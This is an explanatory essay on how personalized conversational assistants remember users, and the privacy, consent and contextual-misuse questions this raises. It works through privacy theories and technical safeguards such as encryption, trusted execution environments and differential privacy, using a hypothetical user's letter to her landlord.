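# Privacy, Consent and Misuse of Context in Personalized Conversational AI

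## How conversational AI comes to know its user

Conversational AI is software that holds a conversation in ordinary language, typed or spoken. The best-known are general-purpose assistants: OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use these assistants for recipes and code, and also for help with symptoms, debts, quarrels and awkward letters.

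Two people who ask a conversational AI the same question increasingly get different answers. Personalization means changing what an AI system says according to information about the user. Much of it depends on memory, which is information about a user that a system keeps from one conversation and makes available in later ones. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a new memory system, gives the example of a diver who asks what to buy for automatic flash underwater without mentioning their camera, housing or strobes. Without memory, ChatGPT produces a general checklist and leaves the diver to work out which parts fit together. With memory, it names the diver's equipment and recommends a compatible trigger.

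An assistant's ability to remember earlier conversations is useful, but it can also carry information somewhere the user never meant it to go. For example, a hypothetical user, Ana, asks an assistant whether a cold medicine is safe for her and mentions that she has high blood pressure, because it affects the answer. Three weeks later, she asks the same assistant to write to her landlord about the broken lift in her building. The draft explains that the stairs are hard on her because of her high blood pressure, which she had not told her landlord about.

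### Where the information comes from

The model almost never learns from individual chats, though many people assume it does. In *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, an explainer for the law firm ZwillGen, Loomba and Leong (2026) distinguish between what a model learned in training, its context, and what the application retains for later. What the model learned in training is stored in its parameters, billions of numbers that stay fixed while people chat. The context is the text the model is given during the current interaction. Memory mostly concerns the context and the retained material. Even within a single conversation, the application typically sends the model the earlier messages, or a summary of them, along with each new one.

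Training on the user's own messages is the exception. In *I, Robot?*, Weinberg, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues (2026) did this for an augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) app, a tool for people who cannot rely on speech. They collected the lead author's typed conversation for seven months, then fine-tuned a model on it, meaning they continued the model's training using his messages. The model learned to complete each message from several starting points. Given "hello," it had to produce "how are you?", and given "hello, how" it had to produce "are you?" What such a model learns about its user is spread through its parameters, so nobody can find and delete a single fact.

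Mainstream assistants rely more on saved entries, short notes that the application stores in the user's account. OpenAI added these to ChatGPT in April 2024. Users can also write custom instructions, standing directions about what the assistant should know and how it should reply.

An application can also draw on past chats by searching them with embeddings, numerical representations that let software find passages with similar meanings. A request for dinner ideas might then bring up an old remark about a gluten allergy. Claude's chat search uses this general kind of retrieval, and according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the search appears as a visible step in the conversation. ChatGPT gained access to chat history in April 2025 through a process that OpenAI calls "dreaming", which runs in the background and writes a synthesis of many conversations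 that it later revises. For example, it changes a note that the user is going to Singapore in July to the past tense after the trip.

Connected accounts give the assistant material that the user never typed into it. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* lists uploaded files and Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on, depending on plan and region. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) states that eligible users can opt in to personalization from connected apps. Meta AI draws on Meta's other products, and Meta tells users that it personalizes replies using the age and gender in their profiles and interests inferred from their activity, including the ads they view. Newer agents, which carry out tasks as well as talk, need still wider access. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Muse users can grant permission to read from a service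 separately from permission to change anything in it, and can limit a permission to one task or period. An inbox also contains other people's words. Someone who emailed Ana about a divorce has no settings for controlling how her assistant uses that email. Such a person is called a third party here, meaning someone who is neither the user nor the provider but whose information enters the conversation.

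Everything Ana has typed in the current conversation is in the model's context and can affect the next reply, even with every memory feature off. The system can also draw an inference, a conclusion about a user that the user never stated. It might guess Ana's age or her other prescriptions from a question about cold medicine and blood pressure. These guesses can be wrong, and memory can make a wrong one last. Loomba and Leong imagine a user with a gluten allergy who asks for a bakery for a friend who loves sponge cake. The system wrongly infers that the user no longer has the allergy, saves that, and uses it in later recommendations.

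### From a remark to a changed reply

Information about Ana's blood pressure has to pass through several steps to get from one conversation into the other. Dash, Das and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, traced the first step in ChatGPT's saved-memory system, using records that users had obtained from OpenAI and donated. ChatGPT's model can call tools for tasks such as making images and running code, and a tool named "bio" stores, updates and deletes memory entries. When Ana sends her message about the medicine, the model writes her an answer and may also send the bio tool a message such as "Ana has high blood pressure," which the tool stores. The model therefore decides whether to keep her remark by generating text, just as it generates the advice about the medicine.

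An entry like that one records the fact but not its context. It omits that Ana was checking whether a medicine was safe, and that she might have thought of the exchange as similar to asking a pharmacist.

Three weeks later she opens a new conversation and asks for the letter. Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, set out what happens next in its simplest form. Write Ana's stored memories as a set of short texts, $M_u = \{m_1, \dots, m_n\}$, and her new request as $q$. The application joins them into one prompt $p$, and the model generates a reply $y$ from it:

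$$p = [\,M_u \parallel q\,], \qquad y \sim f_\theta(\cdot \mid p)$$

The bars mean that one text follows the other, and $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. In the second expression, the reply is drawn from the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations of the prompt. The parameters are the same for every user. Ana's memories change only the prompt, because the application adds them to the system prompt, the text it places before the user's words.

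Nothing in this arrangement marks which memories are relevant to the request. The line about blood pressure appears beside her address and her taste in novels, and the model has to work out which ones to ignore. The evidence that commercial assistants work this way comes largely from people who extracted hidden system prompts, so it shows the general design better than the current details. Some products filter the memories first. OpenAI states that ChatGPT looks for relevant context when that is likely to improve a response. In that case, only part of $M_u$ reaches the model, and the filter can also make mistakes.

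Pulipaka and colleagues use the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one area of life inappropriately influences a reply, even though the memory is irrelevant to answering the request correctly. Ana's letter is a similar but harder case because her blood pressure is arguably relevant. A landlord may act faster on a lift problem if a tenant's health is at stake. The assistant did well by a test of relevance, but Ana may still not want her landlord to know about her blood pressure.

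If an assistant uses a remembered detail in a letter it drafts, the user can see that detail when she reads the draft. Memory can also change a reply in ways she can't spot, for example by making the letter more urgent than she would have made it. This is invisible personalization, which the user didn't request and isn't told about when it happens. ChatGPT can list the sources that contributed to a reply beneath it, but OpenAI warns that the list may not show every factor.

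Anthropic states that Claude does not store health topics by default. If the setting works as described, Ana's remark will not become an entry unless she has chosen to include sensitive subjects. Her original chat still stays in her history and, on a paid plan, Claude's separate chat search could find it if she asked about it.

### Requested and system-created memory

The system created the entry about Ana's high blood pressure without being asked, which makes it an automatic memory. If she had typed "remember that I have high blood pressure", it would have been a requested memory. Providers offer both kinds, often in the same list. Anthropic explains that Claude "saves on its own" and that users can also tell it to remember something. In its fairly harmless example of automatic memory, a user mentions that a deadline has moved, and the next conversation starts from the new date.

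Systems seem to create far more memories on their own than users ask for. Dash and colleagues searched the user messages behind 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries for phrases such as "remember", "note that" and "store". They found explicit requests for 84 entries, about 4 percent. Such a search will miss requests in unusual wording, but it would have to miss a great many for requested entries to outnumber the rest. The stored entries included health details. OpenAI has since moved further in this direction with its background synthesis, which is meant to pick up context without anyone asking.

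A memory entry that the user asked for is better evidence of her wishes than one the system created on its own. If Ana says "remember this", she shows that she wants the fact kept, though not that she wants it used in her correspondence. An entry the system created shows only that the memory feature was on when she spoke, and for many users the company had turned it on by default.

### Memory as a default

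By late 2026 all four of the assistants named above had some form of memory. Claude has the clearest default. Anthropic states in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* (August 2026) that memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans, with sensitive topics off. Memory is off by default for business customers on Team and Enterprise plans.

Google made a similar choice when it brought the feature to Britain in 2026. Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announces that the setting "is on by default" and that users can turn it off at any time. Google treats sensitive material differently from Anthropic. It says that, with memory on, Gemini may use sensitive information from a user's chats to personalize replies. If a British user in Ana's position never opened the settings, Gemini could therefore use her blood pressure in later chats,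 whereas Claude should have declined to save it.

ChatGPT's default memory setting is less clear. OpenAI explains how to inspect Memory and switch it off, and notes that the controls vary by plan and region, but gives no general default for personal accounts. The technology site BGR reported in mid-2025 that saved memories were on by default everywhere except the European Union, but that report predates the 2026 redesign, so it is weak evidence of the current default. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes the rollout of Meta AI's memory in one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger, which began at the end of 2024, and Meta's help page explains how to delete remembered details, but neither gives a default.

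### Who can get it, who agreed, and where it belongs

Ana's letter raises three questions that are easy to confuse: who can obtain the data, whether Ana agreed that the provider could keep it, and whether it belongs in this message.

The answers can differ. Suppose that no intruder or employee ever reads Ana's stored entries, and that she asked for the blood pressure note herself. The draft to the landlord can still contain her diagnosis, because the assistant was allowed to read the note. This is contextual misuse, the use of information in a setting whose norms differ from those under which it was shared, even if no outsider obtains the data. Conversely, the assistant might months later warn Ana off another medicine because of her blood pressure, which would be an appropriate use of the information even though it came from a record she never knew existed.

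Engineers have put great effort into controlling access to user data. They use system-level safeguards, which are technical protections for data in storage, transit, training or computation. These include encryption, federated learning (training on users' own devices and sending back only changes to the model), on-device adaptation, secure aggregation (combining many people's contributions so that no single one is visible) and differential privacy (adding calibrated noise to limit what a result reveals about any one person).

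Weinberg and colleagues grant that methods like these protect data, but argue that the methods don't resolve the moment-to-moment tensions over "visibility, consent, and contextual misuse" that arise once personalized AI is part of everyday communication. If they are right, a provider could secure Ana's data very well and still leave her unable to see what the assistant is using, unsure what she has agreed to, and embarrassed in front of her landlord.

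They make the claim in their review of earlier work, as an argument they did not test. Their own study followed one person using a cloud-hosted model and did not compare using a safeguard with going without one. The wording could also mean two different things. The first is that these particular tools do not govern what an authorized assistant does with what it knows, which is plausible from the tools' design alone. The second is that no technical measure could, which is much harder to defend because Anthropic's default against saving health topics is also a technical measure, and it directly affects whether Ana's remark is available to be misused.

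## Theories of privacy and consent applied to an assistant that remembers

The letter to Ana's landlord seems to go wrong somewhere, even though no outsider broke into her account. Whether it does, and where, depends on what privacy is. Contextual integrity, the theory that fits the case most closely, holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it.

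### Contextual integrity

Helen Nissenbaum developed the theory of contextual integrity to explain why people object to surveillance in public places. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) examines shopper cards, closed-circuit television and biometrics, which older theories handled badly because much of the information was already open to view. The theory builds on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres.

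The 2004 article describes two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness cover what information is fitting to reveal in a setting. Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, gives the example of medicine, where it is appropriate for patients to share their physical condition but not their salary. Norms of distribution cover whether the information may move from one party to another. Violating either kind of norm breaches contextual integrity.

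Nissenbaum's 2010 book *Privacy in Context* divides these informational norms more finely, into five parts: the data subject (whom the information is about), the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle (the condition on which the information may be shared). Transmission principles include confidentiality, need, reciprocity, legal compulsion, purchase and consent.

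Nissenbaum (2019) argues in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that a description lacking any of the five is ambiguous. Here are all five for Ana's remark and for the letter, if she sends it as drafted.

| Parameter | Ana's remark to the assistant | The letter to the landlord |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Ana, as someone seeking health advice | Ana, as a tenant |
| Sender | Ana | Ana, using the assistant's draft |
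| Recipient | The assistant's provider | The landlord |
| Information type | A medical condition | The same medical condition |
| Transmission principle | To check that a medicine is safe, perhaps in confidence | To get a lift repaired, with no promise of confidence |

The recipient and the transmission principle change completely. Ana is still the subject, but in a different role, and she now sends words that she didn't write. Only the information type stays the same, so a rule based on type alone treats both flows the same way. Anthropic's default against saving health topics is such a rule. It would keep Ana's blood pressure out of the letter, but also out of a later warning about another medicine.

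Nissenbaum observes that landlords expect tenants to give details of their financial standing. Landlords don't ordinarily expect a diagnosis, so the letter departs from an established norm. This makes it a prima facie violation, meaning a breach unless further argument justifies it. To judge whether it is justified, an evaluator considers who gains and loses, then general values such as fairness and autonomy, and then the purposes of the setting itself.

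The first layer gives a mixed result for Ana. She may get a faster repair, but her landlord may also come to see her as a risk. A disclosure she never chose undermines her autonomy, though one she read and kept hardly does. Disclosure may also undermine the purposes of health care. Nissenbaum argues that patients who fear where their information will go may lie to doctors or stay away. Someone who finds her symptoms in her correspondence might likewise stop mentioning them when she asks about medicines, and get worse advice.

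If Ana spots the sentence and deletes it before sending the letter, the landlord learns nothing, and it is harder to say what norm the draft broke. The provider already had the information and only used it for something else. Nissenbaum's five parameters describe how information moves between parties, so they handle a change of use within one party less well. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has pressed her to add use as a sixth parameter, and she writes that she is "increasingly persuaded", though her reason concerns companies that obtain data by buying other companies. Memory strengthens the case because its purpose is to let the same recipient reuse information.

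### Control and negotiated boundaries

Alan Westin, an American scholar of public law, gave the best-known rival account. The Centre for Internet and Society's *A Critique of Consent in Information Privacy* quotes his definition of privacy as a claim to determine "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about oneself. On this view, what matters about the letter is whether Ana decided what went into it. Nissenbaum rejects the idea that privacy is a right to control information. In *Privacy in Context*, she defends a right to have one's expectations about the flow of information mostly met.

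The communication scholar Sandra Petronio bases her theory, communication privacy management, on relationships. In this theory, people regard private information as something they own. Telling someone makes that person a co-owner, and the two work out who else may know and how much. They state some of these rules and leave others unspoken. Petronio uses the term "boundary turbulence" for what happens when the rules fail or the two people understand them differently. People often respond by renegotiating the rules.

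An assistant is an unusual co-owner of Ana's information. She can set something like a boundary by writing "never mention my health in letters" in her custom instructions, but she would have to foresee the problem. A friend who heard about her blood pressure might ask whether it was a secret, whereas the provider set most of the rules for her data before she said anything.

The three accounts disagree about the helpful warning. Suppose the assistant cautions Ana about another medicine, using an entry she never knew existed. On the control account, her control failed because she had no say in how the information was used. Under contextual integrity, the flow looks acceptable because health information served a health purpose. For Petronio, the answer depends on whether Ana understood her remark to cover later advice.

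The theories disagree in the opposite direction if Ana once agreed that the assistant could use anything it knew in any task, and an agent then sends the letter without showing it to her. If she genuinely agreed, she exercised control, so there is little ground for complaint under Westin's definition. Under contextual integrity, the letter is still suspect, because giving a software company general permission does not change what landlords may expect to learn. On Petronio's account, Ana set a boundary with the provider, but the landlord has become a co-owner of the information without agreeing to any rules.

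The theories agree more about third parties. When a friend emails Ana about a divorce, the information is about the friend, so under Westin's theory the friend also has a claim to control it. Under Petronio's, Ana is a co-owner of the information, bound by the understanding between her and her friend. Nissenbaum uses nearly the same example, the anger people feel when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage. Under all three theories, Ana cannot settle the matter alone by giving the assistant access to her inbox.

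### What consent would require

Providers and the law both rely heavily on consent. Consent counts morally only if the person knows what she is agreeing to, agrees freely, agrees to something specific, and can take it back. European data protection law uses similar conditions.

Information is the hardest condition of consent for an assistant with memory to meet. When Ana mentions her blood pressure, neither she nor the provider knows that she will write to her landlord three weeks later. The later use depends on a request she hasn't made and on text the model hasn't generated. A notice that the assistant "remembers things to personalize replies" is true, but she can learn almost nothing from it about how her blood pressure might come up in the letter. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that clearer policies cannot solve this problem, because notice and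 consent assumes that people can understand every relevant fact when they agree.

Voluntariness seems to be less of a problem, because Ana can turn memory off and still use the assistant, though she would have to repeat herself. That burden is greater for some people, such as an AAC user whose tool predicts what he wants to say from what he said before. The more common problem is that Ana may never have made a choice about memory at all. *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* distinguishes unwitting consent from coerced consent and from consent by people who lack the capacity to give it. Memory that is on by default makes unwitting consent more likely.

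A single memory switch also permits uses as different as the medicine warning and the landlord letter. *The Pathologies of Digital Consent* argues that consent is most valid when choices are infrequent, the possible harm is vivid, and people have reason to choose seriously. Asking before every use would make consent specific, but the choices would be so frequent that people would soon click without reading. Still, a prompt such as "Mention your blood pressure to your landlord?" makes the harm far more vivid than any settings page could. Prompting only when information is about to enter a new context might meet all three conditions reasonably well, provided that the system could recognize such moments.

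Withdrawing consent affects only future use. Ana can delete the entry, which should stop the assistant from drawing on it again, but she can't take the sentence back from her landlord. Deleting the entry may also leave the fact in the original chat, in a later synthesis of many chats, or in an inference the system drew from it. She also has to know that an entry exists before she can withdraw consent to its use.

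A user's consent to storage can be fairly good if the provider asks plainly and shows the stored entries, but consent to later uses is much weaker because few of those uses exist when the user gives it.

### The case against notice and consent

Solon Barocas, a technology ethics researcher, and Nissenbaum criticized consent more broadly well before assistants had memories. Their paper *On Notice* (2009) examined online behavioral advertising, which selects ads for individuals from records of what they do online. They separated tracking, which builds the profile, from targeting, which uses it on a particular person. Removing identifying details eases some worries about tracking but does little about targeting, and consent notices generally don't explain which of the two a user is accepting. They concluded that "even an opt-in regime would lack legitimacy" as long as meaningful notice remained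 an illusion.

Memory similarly involves two steps, such as storing a note about Ana's blood pressure and using it in a letter, but with a single switch she can only accept or refuse both together.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, went further and argued that consent would fail even if companies handled it well. One reason they give is what they call the transparency paradox. A notice short enough to understand leaves out the details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even sophisticated users. Another is that the value of large data sets lies in uses nobody has thought of yet, so companies cannot notify people of them in advance.

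Barocas and Nissenbaum also argue that refusing to disclose information protects a person less as companies get better at inferring it. They call this the "tyranny of the minority", because the disclosures of a few determine what a company can infer about the rest. For example, the retailer Target wanted to identify pregnant customers. Its analysts took the few who had used its baby shower registry, found what was distinctive about their purchases, and searched for the same pattern in everyone else's records, so a woman who had told Target nothing could still receive a pregnancy score.

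A language model does something similar if it guesses Ana's diagnosis from the name of a tablet, because it learned from other people's text which drugs treat which conditions.

Some of the 2009 argument applies less well to assistants. Advertising involved many companies, each with a policy that could change, and no user could follow the data among them. Ana deals mainly with one provider and can often read a list of saved entries, though connected accounts and agents bring back some of the old complexity. The point about unanticipated uses applies almost fully, because assistants routinely answer requests nobody foresaw.

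Barocas and Nissenbaum would keep consent as one protection among several, as in medical research, where a participant signs only after a review board has judged the risks worth taking. For an assistant, the equivalent would be to decide first which uses of memory a provider may offer at all, and then to ask users only about those.

### The defence of individual control

A defender of consent can accept most of this criticism and reply that it discredits only a poor imitation of consent. *Beyond Notice and Choice* defines informational privacy as the ability to determine for yourself when and how others collect and use your information, and holds that this requires free and informed consent. It describes the "choice" in notice and choice as clicking "I agree" or simply using a website.

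Control also allows for differences among people. Ana would rather her landlord didn't know about her blood pressure. A neighbor with the same condition might want it in the first line, because it could get the lift repaired sooner. An assistant can't tell from a norm about landlords and tenants which preference its user has. Users also seem to care about permission. In a survey experiment with 300 American ChatGPT users, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) found that consent affected how appropriate people judged the sharing of their chats, while the recipient had no detectable effect.

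In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis asks what would happen if neutral judges had to apply Nissenbaum's theory in disputes between companies and individuals. Under a consent theory, a company that never discloses a practice has clearly violated privacy. Under contextual integrity, the judge must first weigh efficiency, security, freedom and other values, which the theory does not rank, and must also decide what the context is. For example, Nissenbaum compares people using a search engine to people doing research in a library, but Google could answer that they are consumers of its services, and advertisers would describe them differently again.

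Diamantis expects this vagueness to favor whoever can afford to litigate longest. A practice that survives a challenge can become normal, and the theory then gives little basis for objecting to it. For example, if assistants bring up old remarks for long enough, people may come to expect it. But Diamantis does not defend consent as the alternative, and says notice and choice have given companies nearly free rein. Diamantis also concedes that every other theory may be worse.

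Nissenbaum can accept part of the defence, because consent is already one of her transmission principles. She grants that designers of an app for use among friends might reasonably make the subject's consent the rule for everything, but she denies that consent should be the only test everywhere. On this view, Ana is free to tell her landlord whatever she likes, but leaving a setting untouched does not count as deciding to tell him.

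### Unsettled norms for talking to an assistant

Applying contextual integrity requires established norms, and people have not yet settled how an assistant should treat what they tell it. One response is to borrow norms from a familiar role, though the choice of role largely determines the verdict. If the assistant resembles a pharmacist, Ana could expect her remark to stay confidential, and the letter violates that expectation. If it resembles a personal secretary, who uses everything she knows on her employer's behalf, then including the blood pressure in a draft for approval looks like competent work.

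The philosopher Alexandra Prégent objects to this kind of borrowing in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology* (2025), where CI stands for contextual integrity. Prégent points out that norms in this theory get their authority from the setting that shaped them, so applying a library's norms to web search undercuts the reason for trusting them. Borrowing norms also leaves the evaluation open to manipulation. An evaluator who compared search engines with newspapers or the Yellow Pages, which are also public stores of information, would start from open access instead of strict confidentiality and could approve the tracking that Nissenbaum condemned.

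Even within one setting, evaluators may disagree about which norm prevails. American librarians promised borrowers confidentiality, but the Patriot Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, let the government obtain borrowing records. Prégent concludes that the theory can assess technologies that upset a setting's norms and values only after new norms have formed. *Socially Disruptive Technologies, Contextual Integrity, and Conservatism About Moral Change* (van de Poel, 2022) raises a related concern that favoring existing norms, as the theory does, may work poorly when a technology creates new kinds of moral problems.

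In the 2019 article, Nissenbaum concedes that many new practices have no reasonable precursor for comparison. She says that an evaluator can then map the flow with the five parameters and go directly to interests, values and purposes. This keeps the method usable, but makes it depend on the judgments on which Prégent and Diamantis expect people to disagree.

In Ana's case, the repair request is easier to judge than the assistant's memory, because people have long written to landlords and know roughly what belongs in such a request, while talking to an assistant is new. For the same reason, contextual integrity gives firmer guidance about what an assistant should put into a letter, a work email or a school form than about what it may remember.

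### The checklist objection

Computer scientists have eagerly adopted contextual integrity, partly because its five parameters are easy to turn into data fields. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, argue that computer scientists have mostly abandoned the theory in the process. They examined nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models and checked each against four of the theory's tenets: that privacy is appropriate flow, that appropriate flows follow privacy norms, that a flow has five parameters, and that norms need ethical evaluation.

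Seven of the nine papers used all five parameters of contextual integrity. Only one treated privacy as the appropriate flow of information, while the others treated it as something else, such as preventing leaks of sensitive data or sharing as little as possible. None met the criterion for norms, because all of them used substitutes such as statutes, general instructions or the preferences of survey participants. None mentioned the theory's procedure for judging whether a norm is legitimate.

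Substitutes such as legality and popular preference can give wrong answers. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu note that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. Conversely, patients may dislike a rule that doctors must report certain diseases, even though the rule serves the purposes of health care. One of the nine systems defines private information as whatever is irrelevant to the task, a test that Ana's letter could pass.

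The complaint predates language models. Diamantis cites a 2017 survey in which Benthall, Gürses and Nissenbaum found that no computer science paper they reviewed based its technical work on the normative part of the theory.

Still, Shvartzshnaider and Duddu set a demanding standard. They suggest that agreeing on norms may take deliberation among researchers, officials and industry, which an assistant can't arrange before drafting a letter. Nissenbaum allows people to accept some of her theses without the rest. Nor do the two critics call the nine works useless. They ask researchers who borrow the five parameters to say whether they measured legal compliance, data minimization, popular preference or something else. If a benchmark built from the theory takes its correct answers from a poll, a high score means that a model agrees with most of the people polled, whose view Ana may not share.

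## What technical safeguards guarantee, and to whom

A precise security guarantee specifies the adversary, what that adversary cannot learn, and the conditions under which the guarantee holds. Ana's blood pressure could reach an eavesdropper on a café's wifi, a thief who copies the provider's disks, a curious employee, the provider itself, another user, or her landlord. Each safeguard stops only some of these adversaries.

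### Encryption and access control

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. OpenAI states that it encrypts users' content in transit, including on the way to its service providers, and at rest (in storage). This protects the content from eavesdroppers and from a thief who gets the disks without the keys. It doesn't hide anything from OpenAI, whose servers have to decrypt Ana's words to answer them. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* explains that a storage company can hold files it can't read because it only has to copy bytes, but a server that searches or analyzes data ordinarily needs the unencrypted version.

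End-to-end encryption, which WhatsApp and Signal use, gives the keys only to the people in the conversation, so the company carrying their messages can't read them. When Ana writes to an ordinary cloud assistant, though, the recipient is the company's own model, so end-to-end encryption wouldn't hide her messages from the company.

Some business customers hold their own master key. According to OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ*, a customer who revokes the key cuts off access within an hour. An employer can therefore lock OpenAI out of stored data, but holding the key doesn't hide the data from OpenAI while the service is in use.

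Access control determines which people and programs may open data. In October 2026 OpenAI began rolling out locked chats, which users open with a PIN. *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN* (Tronco, 2026) reports that the lock doesn't change how OpenAI stores the chats or whether it trains on them. According to OpenAI's *Using locked chats in ChatGPT*, locking a chat also doesn't remove what ChatGPT has already remembered from it. If Ana locks the chat about cold medicine a day after having it, someone who borrows her laptop can't open it, but ChatGPT can still mention her blood pressure in the letter.

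### On-device processing

If the model runs on Ana's phone, her data does not have to reach the provider. Meta built a scam detector for WhatsApp that uses a model on the phone to examine messages, and Meta says their content never leaves the device. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, an article for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) call AI features that run entirely on the device "less concerning". Most of their doubts are about features that need a server.

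On-device processing protects Ana against the provider, its employees, anyone who hacks it, and any court that orders it to hand over records. This protection holds only if the phone is secure and the app doesn't upload or back up the data.

On-device processing requires a model small enough for a phone. Weinberg and colleagues tried such models for their AAC app, including Google's Gemma 3, whose sentences became much less coherent after fine-tuning. They chose the cloud-hosted GPT-4.1-mini because it sounded most like the lead author in English and Spanish, which meant uploading his messages to OpenAI's servers. His judgment of a few models is weak evidence about on-device AI in general, but it shows why someone who cares about privacy might still choose the cloud.

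### Protected cloud computation

Several companies now try to give cloud users something close to the privacy of a phone by using a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated part of a processor. Encrypted data goes in, and the chip decrypts and processes it where the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read it. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), this became practical for AI because graphics processors, the chips that run large models, now support it. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) measured a modest throughput loss of 4 to 8 percent on Nvidia's H100 chips, and the loss shrank as the workload grew.

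Ana's phone must also verify that it is connected to a real TEE running the right program, which it does through remote attestation. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's maker. The phone, or a service it trusts, checks the signature and the fingerprint before any data enters the TEE. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes a design in which only the user's device and the selected TEEs can decrypt a request, and the system keeps no access to the messages after the session.

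Meta has since built Incognito Chat on this system, and Google has a similar one called Private AI Compute. TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy* lists Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, among its first uses. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces that Apple is extending its system from its own data centers to Google's.

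The guarantee depends on many implementation details. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit before launch that found 28 issues, eight of them severe. In one, the server loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have added code that copied every message without changing the fingerprint. In another, nothing in the attestation showed that it was fresh, so an attacker who broke into a TEE once could have reused its credentials indefinitely on a fake server. Meta fixed 16 of the issues fully and four partly, and left eight minor ones unfixed. The auditors blamed the implementation rather than the idea of a TEE, but they expect other companies to make the same mistakes.

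Even when a technical safeguard is implemented flawlessly, users still have to trust someone. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) promises that a user's data is inaccessible to everyone else, "including Google". Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025), in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, an audit that Google commissioned from the security firm NCC Group, find strong protection against a rogue administrator. But they conclude that Google as an organization could still extract the data if it decided to, because it designs the chips and runs the service that certifies which servers are genuine.

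The auditors consider this unavoidable for now. Fully homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting it, is many orders of magnitude too slow for an AI model, and splitting the computation among independent companies is also infeasible. Apple spreads the trust more widely. If a compromised component could leak user data, its attestation relies on at least two independent vendors. Apple also says it will publish all the software for outsiders to inspect.

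### Federated learning and secure aggregation

Federated learning protects data that a company wants to use for training. The server sends the current model to many phones. Each phone trains it on local data and returns only the change in the parameters, and the server averages the changes before the next round. If $\theta_t$ is the model in round $t$ and $\Delta_i$ is the change from phone $i$, then in the simplest version

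$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Delta_i$$

The messages stay on the phones, but the change each phone sends to the server can reveal a good deal about them. Secure aggregation hides the individual changes from the server. Suppose Ana's phone has to report 5 and another user's phone 3. The two phones agree on a random number, say 17, which Ana's phone adds and the other subtracts. The server receives 22 and −14, which reveal only that the original numbers sum to 8. Real protocols use many phones, much larger random numbers and a way to cope with phones that drop out. Their protection depends on the server not colluding with too many of the participants, because if everyone except Ana revealed their numbers, the server could subtract them from the total to find hers.

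Both methods suit a model that many people share. Weinberg and colleagues trained their model on one man's messages, so there was no one else's data to average with his. Mainstream assistants put Ana's blood pressure in the prompt rather than the model's parameters, and neither method applies to data in the prompt.

### Differential privacy

A sum or a trained model can still give away something about the people behind it. Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith defined in 2006, puts a number on how much. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a procedure that involves some randomness. It is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two data sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in whether they include one person's data, taken in either order, and for any set of outputs $S$,

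$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D')\in S]$$

Removing one person's data changes the probability of any output by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$. That factor is about 1.1 when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and about 2.7 when $\varepsilon$ is 1, so a smaller $\varepsilon$ gives a stronger guarantee. A common variant lets the probability exceed this limit by a tiny amount, $\delta$.

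In central differential privacy, a company collects the true data and adds noise to the results it releases. This protects Ana against anyone who sees the results, but she has to trust the company with her data. In local differential privacy, her phone adds noise to her data before sending it, so she doesn't have to trust the company.

For example, a survey might ask whether Ana has high blood pressure, and her phone might give the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely if she has the condition as if she doesn't, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1. Nobody can be sure whether Ana has the condition, but the survey can still estimate how common it is. If 35 percent of phones report "yes", about 20 percent of the users have it, because $0.75 \times 0.2 + 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.35$. The same noise would make the assistant unreliable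 for Ana, because it would get her blood pressure wrong a quarter of the time when she asked about a medicine.

Companies use differential privacy for statistics. To check whether WhatsApp's scam detector is working, Meta processes a few signals inside trusted execution environments and releases only differentially private totals. Google's brief describes a similar arrangement for Private AI Compute. Both systems add noise only to what the company learns about its users as a group and leave each user's own result unchanged.

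Differential privacy also permits conclusions about Ana that don't depend on her data. A model that guesses her condition from the name of her medication could have done so even if she had never contributed any data.

### Why Ana's own reply has to be an exception

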